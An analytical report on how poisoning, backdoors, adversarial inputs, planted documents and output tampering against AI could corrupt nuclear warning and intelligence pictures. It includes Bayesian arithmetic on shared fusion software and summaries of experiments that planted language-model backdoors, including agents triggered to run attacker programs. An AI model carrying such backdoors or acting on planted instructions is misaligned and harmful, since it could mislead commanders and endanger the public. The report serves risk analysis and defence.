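# Tampering with AI data and outputs to corrupt nuclear situational awareness

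## How nuclear warning works and where AI enters it

Nuclear-armed states use networks of satellites, radars, communication links and command posts to determine whether a nuclear attack is under way, where it came from and where it will land. Computers have done part of this work since the Cold War. The United States is now adding newer forms of artificial intelligence (AI) to the systems that collect, combine and summarise this information, and other nuclear powers are probably doing the same. An adversary who tampered with that AI could trigger a false warning, hide a real attack, or make leaders unwilling to believe a true warning. The adversary could alter the AI's training data, the information it receives in use, or the results it displays.

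No attack of this kind on a nuclear warning system appears in the public record, so anyone judging the danger has to rely on indirect evidence. That evidence is hard to weigh without some knowledge of how a warning reaches a leader.

A warning system can report something that is not happening (a false positive) or miss something that is (a false negative). Either error distorts situational awareness, the specialist term for what leaders and their staffs believe is happening now, including whether an attack is under way and who is attacking.

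Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the American military's name for the people, procedures, sensors and networks through which a leader receives warning and directs nuclear forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), cites an estimate of more than 200 separate American systems on the ground, in the air and in space. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs American nuclear operations, told the Senate that NC3 has three tasks: detect, decide and direct (*Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton*, 2025). Radars, satellites and intelligence sources handle detection. A second group of systems gives the president and advisers time and means to consider options, and a third carries the order to the forces. Corrupted situational awareness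 is a problem for detection and decision.

### From the sensor to the leader

The most detailed public account of the American warning chain is a 2011 STRATCOM instruction, which the Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained in redacted form under freedom-of-information law. Hayes (2026) summarises it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. He cautions that newer equipment may have replaced some of what the instruction describes, but he considers the basic design just as relevant now.

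An intercontinental missile takes about thirty minutes to reach its target, and a missile from a submarine near the coast may take half that or less. Its engine burns for the first few minutes, and infrared satellites can pick up the heat. They also pick up sun glare and aurora, so software and operators must separate a launch from the background. The instruction calls this step detection. The next step, discrimination, is working out from location and heading whether the missile threatens the United States or its allies. Notification then passes the finding to command centres. Every step involves a trade-off between doing the job well and producing spurious reports. Operators can adjust the balance, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated", according to the instruction.

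Sensor messages travel to a correlation centre simultaneously over a fast link that might not survive an attack and a slower one that should. Software at the centre discards whichever copy arrives second. Several minutes into its flight, the missile comes into view of ground radars. Hayes lists early-warning radars in Alaska and on Cape Cod, and upgraded ones in Greenland, California and England. Computers use the tracks to calculate each missile's path, impact point and time to impact. Saltini and colleagues write that the computers also check the tracks against intelligence databases to help judge whether the alarm is genuine.

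People assess the warning reports. At the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian organisation, staff correlate the reports and recommend how to interpret them, and the commander validates the event and warns both governments. *Defensive Watch*, a Cold War account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the NORAD command director calling sensor sites around the world while the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon opens a conference line with the other command posts. If the launch looks threatening, officers convene a higher-level call, the Threat Assessment Conference, which includes the White House.

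Timings from such calls seldom become public. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), a memo to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, from his military assistant, gives them for a call on the night of 14 March 1980. Sensors had detected launches from the Kuril Islands, which was not unusual, but one missile's possible paths extended to Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom was on the line within a minute of the call's start. Officers ended the call after five minutes, once they had established that both missiles were coming down in Kamchatka.

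An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target, so five minutes is a sixth of its flight. Satellites need a minute or so to detect the launch, radar tracking and assessment take several more, and the order to fire needs time to reach the forces. A leader who wanted to fire before the warheads landed would have perhaps ten minutes to decide, quite possibly fewer. These figures are rough because the actual allotments are secret, and a submarine attack would shrink all of them.

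### Two kinds of sensor

The main defence against false alarms is dual phenomenology, the rule that two types of sensor based on different physics must confirm a missile attack. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning missile motor, while radars detect echoes from solid objects. Sun glare may cause a false detection by the satellite, and space debris may cause one by the radar, but a single natural accident is unlikely to produce matching false detections in both at once.

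Saltini and colleagues write that the American system generates an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. Practice was looser around 1980. The Kuril call was based on a projected path and began before anyone knew where the missiles would fall. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* records another conference, in October 1979, after one radar misread a space object. Hayes describes the two-sensor rule, known as dual phenomenology, as a way to set the threat level of an event that satellites have already reported. On that reading, the rule governs how much confidence officers place in a warning but does not keep a doubtful one from reaching the White House.

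The rule guards against a fault in one type of sensor but does little about a fault in something that both types share. Satellite and radar data arrive separately at the correlation centre, but the same correlation software merges them and the same displays show the result. A fault or compromise in that software or those displays could mislead both supposedly independent channels at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure. The different physics of the two sensor types doesn't protect against this.

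American forces overseas use a different warning standard. Short-range missiles arrive so quickly that regional commanders have adopted what the STRATCOM instruction calls "assured" warning, in which they put speed ahead of certainty and accept more false reports. Air-defence crews near a front line accept as normal a false positive that would be intolerable in a message to the president.

### The slower picture

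Long before a warning system can detect missiles in flight, intelligence agencies watch for signs of preparation, such as launchers leaving their garrisons, submarines putting to sea, and unusual traffic on military networks. Leaders who fear an attack will base much of their judgment on this intelligence. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that if a state plans to launch on warning, its leaders may have only minutes to decide, while in other cases they may have days or weeks.

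Sources use the term "strategic warning" differently. Saltini and colleagues use it for the sensor chain that detects a nuclear attack. The STRATCOM instruction uses it for notice, minutes or days ahead, that hostilities may be imminent, and says this notice would probably come from intelligence. Hayes observes that the instruction conflates the two ideas. "Missile warning" and "intelligence picture" are clearer names, and the distinction matters because the two draw on different data. Missile warning depends mainly on a limited set of government sensors built for the task. The intelligence picture includes satellite photographs, intercepted signals and open sources such as news and social media, and an outsider can plant or stage material in several of these.

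American planners have wanted to combine long-range indications with tactical ones for some time. In *Understanding the Indications and Warning Efforts of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense*, Hensley, Caviness and colleagues argued that defending the homeland requires four commands, including STRATCOM and NORAD, to do this. A radar track is easier to interpret for someone who knows what the other side was doing last week. But combining the two also means that an error in the long-range indications can bias how people interpret the tactical ones.

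A decision-support system does this combining. It is software that gathers, fuses, ranks or summarises information for a human decision-maker. Saltini and colleagues describe such systems as the part of NC3 that turns sensor data, intelligence reports and communications into maps, dashboards and forecasts for commanders.

### Shared systems and national differences

Most American NC3 systems serve both conventional and nuclear missions, an overlap analysts call entanglement. The upgraded radars in Greenland, California and England, for instance, warn of nuclear attack and also feed tracking data to missile defences. The usual worry is that a state that physically attacks a radar to win a conventional battle may appear to be blinding its opponent before a nuclear one. Tampering raises a similar problem, because an intruder who corrupts an intelligence database for ordinary military advantage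 might also corrupt what a nuclear commander reads, without meaning to or ever finding out.

Russia also uses some radars for both early warning and missile defence. *Route to Armageddon* (Postol, 2022) shows how X-rays from a high-altitude nuclear explosion would ionise the air and blind these radars. Like the American system, Russia's is large and decades old, with hundreds of nodes under a single decision-maker. It includes Perimeter, a Soviet system that Western writers nicknamed Dead Hand and often cite as an early example of automation in nuclear command.

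Saltini and colleagues give less detail on China, India and Pakistan. China has a simpler system with less old hardware, so it can install new technology faster, though their evidence is a 2019 survey and China's forces have grown a great deal since. In India, a Political Council under the prime minister sits above an Executive Council. Pakistan's National Command Authority also answers to its prime minister, but a military body, the Strategic Plans Division, has practical control. Both countries keep their command hubs close to the political capital and have less infrastructure overall, which raises the concern that one failure could disable or mislead the whole system. Because they are neighbours, their missiles also have much less distance to cover, which would leave little time to check a doubtful warning.

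### What is publicly known about AI in these functions

The clearest evidence of AI in working use is for rule-based systems, the oldest kind of AI. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, report that missile early-warning systems rely on rule-based AI to identify a launch and its trajectory before passing the result to human operators for validation. Engineers write the rules, and the same input always gives the same output. Many people would call this automation rather than AI. Mishra and Reiner also describe Pathfinder, a NORAD system that fuses previously separate data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one operating picture. Their source is a 2021 news report. Because NORAD watches for aircraft as well as missiles, Pathfinder is good evidence that a warning command uses machines to fuse data,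 but weaker evidence that the missile-warning chain does.

Commercial AI is more established in intelligence analysis. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes the work of Rhombus, a company with a $200 million US Air Force contract for an AI platform to support strategic decisions. Rhombus has reportedly tracked North Korean missile launches for a government client. Its officials say their product helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by recognising activity at Pakistani bases that observers could have mistaken for nuclear preparations, but nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed this. According to the magazine, one Rhombus product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. That is 78 per cent, but the figure does not separate false positives from false negatives, or trivial predictions from grave ones, so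 it is of little use in judging how well the product could warn of war. The magazine's broader claim, that the AI behind the 2026 bombing campaign in Iran is now coming to the nuclear arsenal, is an inference from contracts and commanders' statements.

Official plans are easier to document than systems in service. Cotton told the Senate in March 2025 that STRATCOM "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate human decision-making", with people keeping authority over nuclear use. Saltini and colleagues took his statement to mean that AI is "central" to modernising NC3, but its section on AI is more modest. Much of that section concerns detecting intruders on NC3 networks, and it refers to "opportunities" to "bridge the gap" toward adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which implies that a gap remained.

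The Pentagon's tone had changed by 9 January 2026, when a strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, ordered an "AI-first" force. One of its seven lead projects, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, GenAI.mil, is meant to give three million personnel access to leading commercial models at every level of classification. The memorandum requires the latest models to be delivered within 30 days of their public release, lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and asserts that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, by Annett and Giordano, mentions one planned result, which is to integrate Grok, a model from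 Elon Musk's company xAI, on classified and unclassified networks.

The memorandum never mentions nuclear weapons or NC3, but it instructs every combatant command, including STRATCOM, to choose at least three projects to follow the lead ones, and it refers to further initiatives in a classified annex. Its approach fits poorly with the regime that Hayes describes, in which review boards keep "strict control" over the architecture and procedures of missile warning so that nobody changes them casually. There is no public information on whether the 30-day cycle applies to nuclear systems. Even if it does not, a model outside those systems could still help write assessments that the people working within them read.

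Admiral Richard Correll, STRATCOM's current commander, said in August 2026 that controlling information may become as consequential as controlling physical terrain, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026). GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports his view that states are experimenting with deepfakes and investing heavily in ways to manipulate perceptions and narrow leaders' political choices. He was describing influence campaigns rather than sabotage of warning software, though both aim to change what decision-makers believe.

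Claims that go beyond the plans rely heavily on inference. Saltini and colleagues consider it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI into NC3 has begun, partly because two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, work with American nuclear laboratories. Those partnerships concern research and risk evaluation, and the laboratories do not run the warning system. Saltini and colleagues also expect a naval data link to gain AI for combining sensor data, though they acknowledge that the manufacturer's description does not mention AI. Shanahan, writing two months later, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures, but he thought indirect integration through neighbouring intelligence and conventional systems was "all but certain".

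Some of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish older rule-based software from models that learn from data. The rest comes from secrecy. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, argues that AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex" and that only the decision to use a weapon must stay with the president. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, says in the same conversation that how each country is integrating AI into its military is a well-kept secret. Outsiders do not know which models are in use near nuclear warning systems, what data trained them, how they performed in tests, or who may change them. The public record is even thinner for Russia, China, India and Pakistan.

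### Where tampering could occur

An attacker could interfere at four points on the path. The first is the training data or the model itself. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. It can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present. The second is the live input, where the attacker does not change the model but feeds it false data or an adversarial input, meaning one altered so that a sound model misreads it. The third is the fusion step, where software decides which reports describe the same event and how much weight to give each. The fourth is the displayed output, which an intruder could change after processing finishes but before anyone sees it.

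| Place on the path | Missile warning | Intelligence picture |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and models | Rule-based software has no training data to poison; an attacker would need to alter code or thresholds | Commercial models learn partly from public data, and new versions may arrive every month |
| Live inputs | Heat signatures and radar echoes, mostly from government sensors | Photographs, intercepts and open sources, some of which outsiders can fake or stage |
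| Fusion step | Correlation of satellite and radar reports under tight configuration control | Many sources of uneven quality, which software may merge before an analyst reads them |
| Displayed outputs | Tracks, impact points and countdowns that sensor crews can check by telephone | Rankings and written summaries that few readers will compare with the raw material |

Missile warning looks safer than intelligence at nearly every point, mostly because it still relies on long-standing practices such as using human-written rules and dedicated sensors and making changes slowly and deliberately. Modernisation could erode that safety if learned models replace the rules. Intelligence already has more openings for tampering, and the two systems are connected. When computers check a radar track against intelligence databases to judge whether an alarm is genuine, a false entry in those databases can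 affect the judgement even if every satellite and radar is working properly. Shanahan adds that leaders may not know that AI helped form the picture in front of them, in which case they would have no particular reason to question it.

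## What theory says about tampering and false alarms

An attacker who wants to corrupt a warning needs access to training data, a model, a sensor feed, a document store or a screen. The current reference list of attacks on AI is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's standards agency. It sorts attacks by when they happen, what the attacker wants and controls, and how much the attacker knows. Two of the aims it lists bear on nuclear warning. An availability breakdown denies people timely and reliable use of a system, and an integrity violation makes the system produce the result the attacker wants. Fabricating a missile attack or hiding a real one would be an integrity violation.

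### Forms of tampering and the access each needs

| Form | What the attacker does | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| General poisoning | Adds or alters training examples so that the model makes more mistakes of every kind | Part of the training data |
| Targeted poisoning | Adds or alters training examples so that the model misjudges one case, or a few, picked in advance | Part of the training data |
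| Backdoor | Teaches the model to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger appears | Part of the training data and, later, the input that carries the trigger; or else the model or its source code |
| Adversarial input | Alters an input so that a sound model misreads it | The input, with some knowledge of the model, a way to query it, or a similar model to study |
| Planted document | Puts text where a language model will retrieve it | A web page, file or database that the model reads |
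| Output tampering | Changes a result after the system has computed it | The software or machine that displays the result |

General poisoning was the first kind that researchers found. Vassilev and colleagues describe early research on spam filters, in which attackers filled "spam" training messages with words from ordinary mail. This raised the filter's false positives, so it began to block legitimate messages. In another of their examples, which is closer to missile warning, detectors that guard industrial plants against sabotage often need retraining on recent operating data because the plant's normal signals drift. An attacker who imitates a corrupted sensor's signals during retraining can train the detector to miss a real attack later. A warning model retrained on recent sensor data would have the same weakness, though today's rule-based software does not.

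An outsider often cannot choose the labels on training examples. If an intelligence agency's own analysts label its satellite photographs, an adversary cannot mark a missile launcher as a lorry, but it can influence what the photographs show. Researchers call an attack clean-label poisoning when every label is correct and the examples themselves corrupt the model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, clean-label backdoors typically take more poisoned examples than ordinary ones, but they rely on a more realistic assumption about what an attacker can control.

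Backdoors are unusual in that the attacker must control both the training data and a later input. A state under satellite observation can control the later input because it decides what its own launchers and bases look like. In experiments on face recognition, ordinary objects such as sunglasses and earrings have served as triggers. The state can also create adversarial inputs by altering its own equipment, without breaking into anyone's computer.

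Such a state would usually lack knowledge of the model. Attacks are easiest to design with full knowledge of a model's internals and harder with only the ability to send it inputs and see its outputs. An adversary should have neither for a classified system. It could still design an attack against a substitute model, and such attacks often transfer to the target because different models learn similar boundaries between categories. The use of commercial models on military networks makes this easier, because an adversary may be able to study a public version of the same model.

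Planted documents work because a language model receives its instructions and the text it reads through the same channel, so a sentence in a retrieved file can act as a command. Vassilev and colleagues list results researchers have produced this way, including wrong summaries, answers chosen by the attacker, and the suppression of particular sources. An attacker can also plant false facts. Either method would affect the intelligence picture far more than the missile-warning chain, which does not rely on documents.

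The NIST taxonomy does not cover output tampering, because Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the machines that host an AI system to ordinary cybersecurity. The nearest standard definition comes from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation that catalogues intruders' techniques. Its entry for "Runtime Data Manipulation" covers changes to data as a user views it, and separate entries cover changes to stored data and data in transit. All three techniques require a break-in but do not require AI.

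An attacker may be able to poison a future AI system without breaking in, just by leaving corrupted material where the system is likely to pick it up. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, argues that poisoning exploits routine practices such as collecting public data and reusing other people's models. This argument is strong for language models trained on the web but weak for software fed by dedicated military sensors.

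Nuclear specialists already know about these problems. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, cited both data poisoning and spoofed inputs as reasons machine learning was not mature enough to run nuclear operations without human control. They thought cautious bureaucracies were unlikely to lead in adopting the technology. The Pentagon's 2026 order for an "AI-first" force makes that forecast look doubtful for the American military as a whole, but there isn't enough public information to tell whether it holds for the nuclear forces.

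### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers until it makes as few errors as possible on the training examples. A poisoner takes advantage of this by choosing some of the examples. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) presents the situation as a game in which the defender wants to make the model's error small and the attacker wants to make it large. The attacker moves first, and has to predict how the defender's training will respond. In symbols:

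$$\max_{D_p} \; L\big(D_{val}, \theta^*\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; L\big(D_{tr} \cup D_p, \theta\big)$$

- $D_{tr}$ is the clean training data, and $D_p$ is the poisoned data that the attacker adds. The sign $\cup$ means that the defender trains on the two together.
- $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, its parameters.
- $L$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong a model with given parameters is on given data.
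- $\arg\min$ picks out the parameters that make the loss smallest, so $\theta^*$ is the model that the defender ends up with.
- $D_{val}$ is a set of clean examples on which the attacker measures the damage.

The right-hand part is ordinary training by a defender who does not know that some of the data is bad, and the left-hand part is the attacker's choice of that bad data. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that the poisoned data affects the final error only through the trained model. The attacker never touches the clean examples in $D_{val}$. The harm comes entirely from the defender fitting the model to everything in the training set.

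Solving the problem takes a lot of computation. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes one approach, which alternates between training the model on the current mixture and adjusting the poisoned examples in whatever direction most increases the error, so every adjustment requires more training. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), early methods needed an exact solution to the inner problem, which is possible only for simple models. Attackers on larger models therefore use approximations that give good poison but not the best possible. They may also have to guess the training data and method, which the formula treats as known. The formula as written also puts no limit on the size of $D_p$, though a real attacker controls only a small share of the data. It therefore describes a worst case, and only experiments can show how close a practical attack comes to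 it.

For an attack on a single case, the attacker replaces the outer goal. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) gives it in essentially this form:

$$\min_{D_p} \; L\big(x_t, y_t, \theta^*\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the target, say a photograph of one particular missile base, and $y_t$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants, say "no unusual activity". The attacker now minimises the loss, because a low loss on a wrong answer means the model has learned to give it. The defender's training is the same as before. The defender does not know which case the attacker has picked, which is a large part of why Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". The attacker does not need the model to do badly on any other photograph.

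### Why accuracy tests can miss a backdoor

Engineers normally test a model on clean examples held back from training and count how many it gets right. This test usually detects general poisoning, which lowers the score. A backdoor can leave the score unchanged, because the attacker wants the model to pass the test by answering normal inputs correctly, and to give a chosen wrong answer whenever the trigger is present.

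In an invented case, a model classifies 9,600 of 10,000 test photographs correctly, and an attacker has given it a backdoor that works whenever a trigger appears. If none of the photographs contains the trigger, the score is still 96 per cent. If five contain it, the score falls by at most 0.05 of a percentage point, which is too small to notice. The test result is accurate, but it measures performance only on the inputs the testers thought to include. Testing ten times as many clean photographs would make the score more precise but would not reveal the backdoor.

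Defenders can also try to reconstruct a trigger, look for clusters of odd training examples, or examine the model's internals. Vassilev and colleagues write that most of these methods were built for image classifiers with fixed triggers and work poorly against subtler ones. They also cite a finding that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. Other theoretical work describes hidden functions that no inspection could find, though Vassilev and colleagues leave open whether anyone could use these in practice.

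No state has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to test any learned warning model on simulations, exercises and ordinary missile launches. If an attacker had trained the model to ignore a particular pattern of launches, the first real data showing that pattern might come from an actual attack.

### What two alarms are worth

A system can be accurate by any normal standard and still produce mostly false alarms, because nuclear attacks are so rare. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. All the numbers in this example are invented because the real rates are secret.

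Suppose the chance of an attack in any given hour is one in a million. Two warning channels, one infrared and one radar, each detect a real attack with probability 0.99. In an hour without an attack, each gives a false alarm with probability 0.001. Call these three numbers $p$, $d$ and $f$. After one channel sounds an alarm, the probability of an attack is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f} \approx 0.001$$

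or about 0.1 per cent. The arithmetic is easier to follow as a count. In a billion hours there would be 1,000 attacks, and one channel would detect 990 of them. It would also sound about a million false alarms. So only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

If a warning requires both channels to sound, and their errors are independent, both detect an attack with probability $d^2$, or 0.9801, and both give a false alarm with probability $f^2$, or one in a million. In the same billion hours there would be 980 true double alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so a double alarm means an attack about 49 per cent of the time. The second sensor raises the probability nearly five-hundredfold, which is the arithmetic behind dual phenomenology, the two-sensor rule.

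The result depends on multiplying the two channels' false-alarm rates. If each rate is one in a thousand, the chance that both give a false alarm together is one in a million only if no single cause can set off both.

### When both channels share a fusion step

Suppose that one AI program combines the two channels, and that in one hour out of 10,000 tampering makes it report alarms on both. If $t$ is the probability of such an event, the chance of a false double alarm is no longer $f^2$ but

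$$t + (1-t)\,f^2$$

With $t$ at 0.0001, a billion hours would contain about 100,000 fabricated double alarms, in addition to the 1,000 coincidental ones and the 980 caused by real attacks. Only about 1 per cent of all double alarms would then be genuine. A shared fusion step makes this common-mode failure possible.

A rate of one hour in 10,000 would mean a fabricated attack about every fourteen months. That is surely too high over the long run, since the public record contains no such attacks. But much lower rates also do damage.

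| Chance per hour that tampering sets off both channels | Chance that a double alarm means an attack |
|---|---|
| Zero | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 33% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |

In the last row, two alarms are no stronger evidence than one was at the start, so the second sensor adds nothing. In the second row, tampering happens only about once in 114 years, but it still cuts the original confidence by a third.

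Where the tampering happens matters more than how often it happens. If an attacker who fakes an alarm in one hour out of 10,000 reaches only the radar channel, the infrared channel stays independent, and an alarm on both channels means a real attack about 47 per cent of the time. If the attacker tampers with the shared program just as often, the figure falls to 1 per cent.

Adding sensors does not repair this if they all report through the same program. In an untampered system, a third sensor as good as the first two, with independent errors, would raise the probability of an attack when every sensor gives an alarm from 49 per cent to 99.9 per cent. In the compromised system, that probability would stay at about 1 per cent if the attacker could fake all three reports. If the third report reached the commander without passing through the shared program, for example through a telephone call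 to a radar crew reading its own raw data, three alarms would mean an attack about 91 per cent of the time.

Research on AI models that combine several kinds of data gives this lesson some support. Vassilev and colleagues report that redundancy across data types does not necessarily make a model more robust, and that an attack on one type can mislead the whole model even when the others are untouched. A tampered infrared image, for example, could mislead a model that also has accurate radar data. Researchers have also devised attacks on several types at once. Some studies found that combining data types made models somewhat more resilient, and training a model specifically to use the redundancy may help. None of this work concerned missile-warning software, and hand-written fusion rules may not fail in the same way.

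Hiding an attack works similarly. If each channel independently misses 1 per cent of attacks, both stay silent in 0.01 per cent of attacks, or one in 10,000. If an attacker also has a 1 per cent chance of suppressing both channels in the shared program, about 101 attacks in 10,000 go unreported, a hundredfold increase. The same chance of suppressing only one channel would only double the risk, to 0.02 per cent.

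The share of attacks missed before any tampering depends on what counts as a warning. A rule that required alarms from both sensors would already miss about 2 per cent of attacks, because either sensor might fail, and suppression would raise that to about 3 per cent. A strict rule reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Vassilev and colleagues note a related problem in computer-security software that looks for abnormal activity, where the need for very low rates of both errors leaves models more open to attack.

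### A true warning under suspicion

In the formula, $t$ is the probability that officers assign to tampering, which may have little to do with what any attacker has done. Officers might think there is a 1 per cent chance that an intruder controls the fusion program, and a 1 per cent chance that such an intruder would fake an attack in a given hour. The product is one in 10,000, the figure used above. Their confidence in a double alarm should then be about 1 per cent, even if no intruder controls the program.

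An adversary might therefore cause a true warning to be disbelieved without altering any warning, by letting the other side discover a harmless intrusion or by claiming to have carried one out. Poisoning suits this purpose because it is hard to rule out. Hershkovitz observes that poisoned behaviour can lie dormant until a crisis, "leaving defenders uncertain about whether a model or dataset is clean". The earlier results on detection also suggest that failing to find a backdoor does not prove that a model has none.

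When tampering is much likelier than a coincidence of two natural errors, the probability of an attack after any number of alarms through the shared program cannot rise much above

$$\frac{p}{p+t}$$

So how far officers can trust a warning depends on how likely a real attack is compared with a faked one. If they consider a fake a hundred times more likely, that program's output alone can never make them much more than 1 per cent confident that an attack is real, however many sensors feed into it.

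If a crisis raises the chance of an attack in a given hour a thousandfold, to one in a thousand, while $t$ stays at one in 10,000, a double alarm means an attack about 91 per cent of the time. That would make a crisis a good moment for an attacker to fake a double alarm. But officers might reasonably expect more tampering in a crisis too. If they also raised their estimate of $t$ a thousandfold, the probability of an attack would fall back to about 1 per cent. Bayes' rule does not determine which adjustment is right, so two careful officers could look at the same screen and reach opposite conclusions.

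Suspicion of tampering makes people less likely to believe a true warning, but it also restrains them from acting on a false one. Whether it makes war more or less likely overall depends on how escalation works, which probability alone cannot settle.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example treats an alarm as a yes or a no, but real warnings include details that accumulate by the minute, such as the number of missiles, their tracks and where they will land. An attacker would have to fake a picture that stayed consistent as more radars reported. Officers on the Kuril Islands call of March 1980 relied on impact points to dismiss the threat. Such checks would make a successful fake rarer than a single number suggests, provided the extra detail does not come through the same compromised program.

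Natural errors may also be less independent than the example assumes. A rocket carrying a satellite is hot and solid, so infrared sensors and radars will both detect it correctly, and any mistake lies in how people or software interpret it. Any shared cause of error enters the formula in the same place as $t$. A software fault that sets off both channels once in 10,000 hours reduces the value of a double alarm as much as a saboteur who does so equally often.

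The starting probability is another weak point, because leaders would take it largely from intelligence, which an adversary may find easier to corrupt than a radar. If false intelligence persuaded them that the chance of an attack was one in a thousand instead of one in a million, a single alarm would raise their estimate to about 50 per cent, roughly what two alarms would have produced from the lower starting probability. And if fusion software used the same intelligence to decide whether the alarm was genuine, leaders could count that intelligence twice.

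Fixed hourly rates describe sensor noise better than they describe an adversary, who can choose when to act. A state able to suppress a warning would save that ability for its own attack. A state that wanted to fake a warning could wait until its target was frightened and short of time. Records of past incidents would not give a reliable estimate of how likely either is.

Finally, leaders may respond differently to the same probability. A leader who believed that waiting would mean losing the country's nuclear forces might act on a chance of a real attack far below 50 per cent, while another would refuse to act even at 99 per cent without a confirmed explosion. The example also assumes that people apply Bayes' rule correctly, within minutes, to numbers they have not been given.

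## Experiments that poison training data and models

Experiments show how close a real attacker could come to the worst case that the poisoning formula describes. Researchers have poisoned language models, image classifiers and several other kinds of AI, then tried to detect or undo the damage. They mostly used public text and everyday photographs, so the results apply more directly to AI that helps write intelligence assessments than to AI that might one day evaluate radar tracks.

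### How many documents a backdoor needs

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text that comes mostly from the web. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of chosen examples so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Anyone can publish text that may end up in the pretraining data, but few outsiders can access the fine-tuning data.

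Earlier pretraining experiments measured poison as a share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 2,000 novels, so the size of the training data seemed to offer protection. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the British government's AI Security Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to create a crude backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

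The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The team measured success by perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 indicates noticeably degraded text, and the successfully poisoned models showed rises of more than 200. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the amount of clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's.

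Smaller tests gave similar results. Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They also fine-tuned a chat model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests that were followed by a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the fine-tuning data included 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, and its scores on standard tests barely changed.

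Nobody has shown that 250 documents would suffice for much larger models. The trade site ExecutiveGov told defence readers that the result holds for a model "of any size", which goes beyond what the team tested. Gibberish is also unlikely to mislead a commander. An officer who asked for a summary and got nonsense would lose the use of the tool, perhaps at a bad moment, but would not falsely believe an attack was under way. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the fine-tuning that every commercial model goes through. When they kept training the German-switching model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened.

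### Harmful and subtle behaviour

A follow-up from October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested both a harmful behaviour and the full course of training. Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn each one into an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker. One trigger was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to slip into something the agent read. The other was an ordinary file path, containing a particular company's name, that would come up in the victim's own work.

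Poison made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text, or about half a million documents. After all the clean training, the largest model ran the attacker's command on 92.7 per cent of test prompts with the ordinary trigger and 10.5 per cent with the rare one. Without a trigger it almost never did so. On general benchmarks the poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean one 58.3, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

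Hu and colleagues reached 92.7 per cent by giving the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counting a success if any one of them produced the command. A chance of only 8 per cent on each try would give about that result. Thirty-two tries is a fair allowance for a criminal who wants to break into many computers over several months, but an attacker who wants to corrupt one assessment on one night of a crisis may get a single try.

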